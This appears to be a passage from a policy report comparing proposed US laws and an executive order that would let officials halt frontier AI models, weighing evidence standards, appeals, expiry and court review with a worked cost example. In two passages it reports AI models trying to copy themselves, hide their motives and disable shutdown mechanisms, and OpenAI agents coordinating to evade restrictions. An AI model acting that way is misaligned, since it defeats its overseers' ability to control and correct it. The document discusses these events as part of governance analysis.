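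| Standard of proof | None stated | "Adequate evidence", at a hearing after the first order | None in the sponsors' summary |
| What officials must publish | Nothing, but they must report to Congress | Final orders, renewals and cancellations, with redactions | Nothing specified in the summary |
| Appeal | To Homeland Security within 48 hours, and to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | A hearing at Commerce, then a federal court once the order is final | None in the summary |
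| When it ends | No expiry date | After 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which Commerce can renew | The pause ends when the agency has its rules. The ban is permanent |

### The June executive order

The administration can already influence releases less formally through its June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which relies on companies' cooperation. In *Frontier AI and the Cybersecurity Challenges (with Kevin Frazier)*, Torres (2026) asks whether that cooperation is really voluntary if officials want to review every model before release.

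A voluntary review is harder to challenge than a shutdown order, though it may seem less threatening. Without a formal order, officials don't have to make a finding or meet a standard of proof, and a company has nothing to appeal. The secrecy of the review framework makes a challenge even harder. An executive order also normally stays in force until a president changes or revokes it, so Congress doesn't have to vote to keep it.

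### "Cybersecurity" and "emergency" as reasons for power

*A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) welcomes Congress's interest in AI but warns that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. Almost everyone debating the bills accepts that AI can help attackers break into computers, but that doesn't determine whether Homeland Security, Commerce or the companies should control the switch, or whether an order should last five days or five months. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors at least gave a reason for choosing Commerce, saying that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

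In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency". The Cato Institute replied that he had invoked no legal emergency powers, but that his language could make people less likely to believe a later warning about a real emergency. It also urged legislators to decide now how they would limit the government's power in such an emergency.

The first objection depends on Sanders being wrong about the danger, which Cato does not show. It cites the Y2K computer bug as an earlier scare, for example, but programmers had spent years fixing that bug before 2000. Cato is also libertarian, so it would likely oppose government approval of new technology whatever the evidence. Cato's second point holds whoever is right about AI. Legislators who write the limits before an emergency don't yet know which company or party the power will hurt, so they have more reason to make the limits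 fair.

### The case for acting before anyone can review the evidence

Supporters of emergency powers can reply that a fast-moving danger leaves no time for a hearing. Semafor notes that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. If a runaway system doubled its number of copies every six hours, a 48-hour hearing would allow eight doublings, leaving 256 times as many copies to find. If an official instead spent two hours writing down the reasons for a halt, the number would grow by only about a quarter. The need for speed is therefore a strong argument against requiring a hearing before a halt, but a weak one against requiring a short written finding.

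Slow detection can also delay action more than review does. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had reached the internet and were coordinating to get around its restrictions. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, it did not know that OpenAI's models were responsible, and OpenAI did not say so publicly until five days later. On the day of the disclosure, an official relying on public information would not have known which company to send an order to.

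### How the available limits work, and how they could fail

A written finding made before the order takes effect records what officials knew at the time. DeWitt's Final Report and the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic both came after the decisions had been made. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could issue a provisional order before making its full finding, but the order would have to state a preliminary basis. Officials can still write a finding to fit a decision they have already made. To prevent this, the bill would require a technical assessment that applies Commerce's published methods, but only if Commerce has published any, so a secretary could avoid this constraint by not publishing them.

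Separating the people who assess the danger from those who gain the power would reduce the temptation to exaggerate. Neither House bill does much to separate them. Homeland Security would both determine that an incident had occurred and give the orders. At Commerce, the secretary would appoint the under secretary for AI security and would have to consult them, but would not need their agreement. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises a related concern, because the secretary could more easily overrule a weak office.

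The independent verifiers would have to report an imminent danger, but they could not stop an order based on a false alarm, because the secretary could issue orders without hearing from them. They would also depend on the developer for their contract and on Commerce for their licence, a problem familiar from company audits. Congress could require a verifier's written opinion on every emergency order, including any disagreement with the secretary.

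Prompt outside review is useful only if the reviewer sees the evidence and can end the order. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go to court soon after an order, but it gives judges no standard for deciding whether an incident occurred. The FRONTIER Act is stronger on evidence because Commerce would have to show the company all the information it relied on. By contrast, Anthropic complained in June that it had received only verbal evidence. But under the FRONTIER Act, an officer chosen by the secretary could conduct the hearing, and courts could not normally review a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one.

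There is an exception for claims that the power itself is unconstitutional. It may not cover a claim that officials used a valid power to punish a company's speech, as Judge Lin found they had in the Pentagon case. The D.C. Circuit's deference to the Pentagon shows that judges may accept weak evidence on national security. Experts with security clearances could advise judges, but a president might fire those experts, as happened at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

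Reports to Congress inform people who can hold hearings and change the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, four committees would receive a copy of each order within three days, unclassified as far as practicable. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for the report it requires. Either report could have little effect if legislators don't read it, as with the 2002 Estimate on Iraq. The same could happen if the important part is classified and legislators can't discuss it in public, as Senator Wyden found with the phone records.

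An expiry date makes officials justify a power again or lose it. But renewals can become routine, as they did for Bush's surveillance programme. Commerce could renew a final order every 90 days indefinitely, as long as it made a new finding each time. Routine renewal would be harder if officials could renew an AI order only once without approval from Congress or a judge.

Publishing the finding later lets outsiders compare it with what happened. The FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for publication and lets Commerce make the redactions. It also does not require Commerce to publish a provisional order, so an order that expired after 45 days could remain secret. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the June export order did, would probably end before any court could review it, although Commerce would have to publish its reasons for cancelling it.

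Officials could also avoid all these limits by using another law. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick gave other grounds for his June order, so he could argue that the rule would not apply to a similar order.

### A timeline for an emergency halt

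Suppose an invented company, Calder, has a model that seems to be copying itself onto other companies' servers. Commerce decides it has no time to warn Calder and orders the company to stop using the model. The middle column of the table shows what would happen under the FRONTIER Act if Commerce and Calder each used all the time allowed for the hearing. The right-hand column adds an early outside check and firmer deadlines, which are not in the bill.

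| Day | FRONTIER Act | With an early outside check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce issues a provisional order with preliminary reasons | Commerce adds a one-page written finding that includes any contrary evidence |
| 3 | Four congressional committees have the order and the reasons | A judge with cleared technical advisers also has the evidence |
| 5 | No outsider can yet end the halt | The judge ends the halt or lets it continue |
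| 10 | Calder asks for a hearing | The same, if the halt continues |
| 40 | Commerce finishes the hearing, makes its full finding and issues a final order, which Calder can challenge in court | The same |
| 60 | Commerce must publish the final order, but has no deadline | Commerce publishes its finding, with only the redactions that the judge has approved |
| 130 | The final order expires unless Commerce makes a new finding | It expires unless the judge also approves the new finding |
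| 220 | Commerce can renew the order again | The order expires unless Congress has voted to extend it |

If the halt costs Calder and its customers $20 million a day, a false alarm would cost $800 million by day 40. The early check could reduce that to $100 million by ending the halt on day 5. The check would also reduce the government's bargaining power, because a company that expects to lose $800 million before any court can help it has reason to accept almost any condition that costs less, even one unrelated to the danger.

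But a judge who has only two days to study the evidence will make mistakes. Suppose one alarm in five is real, the judge ends 70% of the false alarms but also 5% of the real ones, and the slower hearing is always right. Ending a false alarm on day 5 saves 35 days, or $700 million, so the early check saves an average of $392 million per alarm (0.8 × 0.7 × $700 million). It also creates a 1% chance (0.2 × 0.05) of releasing a dangerous model.

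If that model would do $1 billion of damage, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe, the early check adds an expected loss of $10 million and is clearly worthwhile. If it would do $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $1 billion, and keeping the model switched off until the full hearing would be better. The two approaches break even at about $39 billion of damage.

A judge could demand less evidence when the possible damage is greater, but officials would then have a reason to exaggerate the damage. The one-page finding should therefore estimate separately how likely the damage is and how large it would be, so that the judge can question each estimate and the public can later compare both with the evidence.
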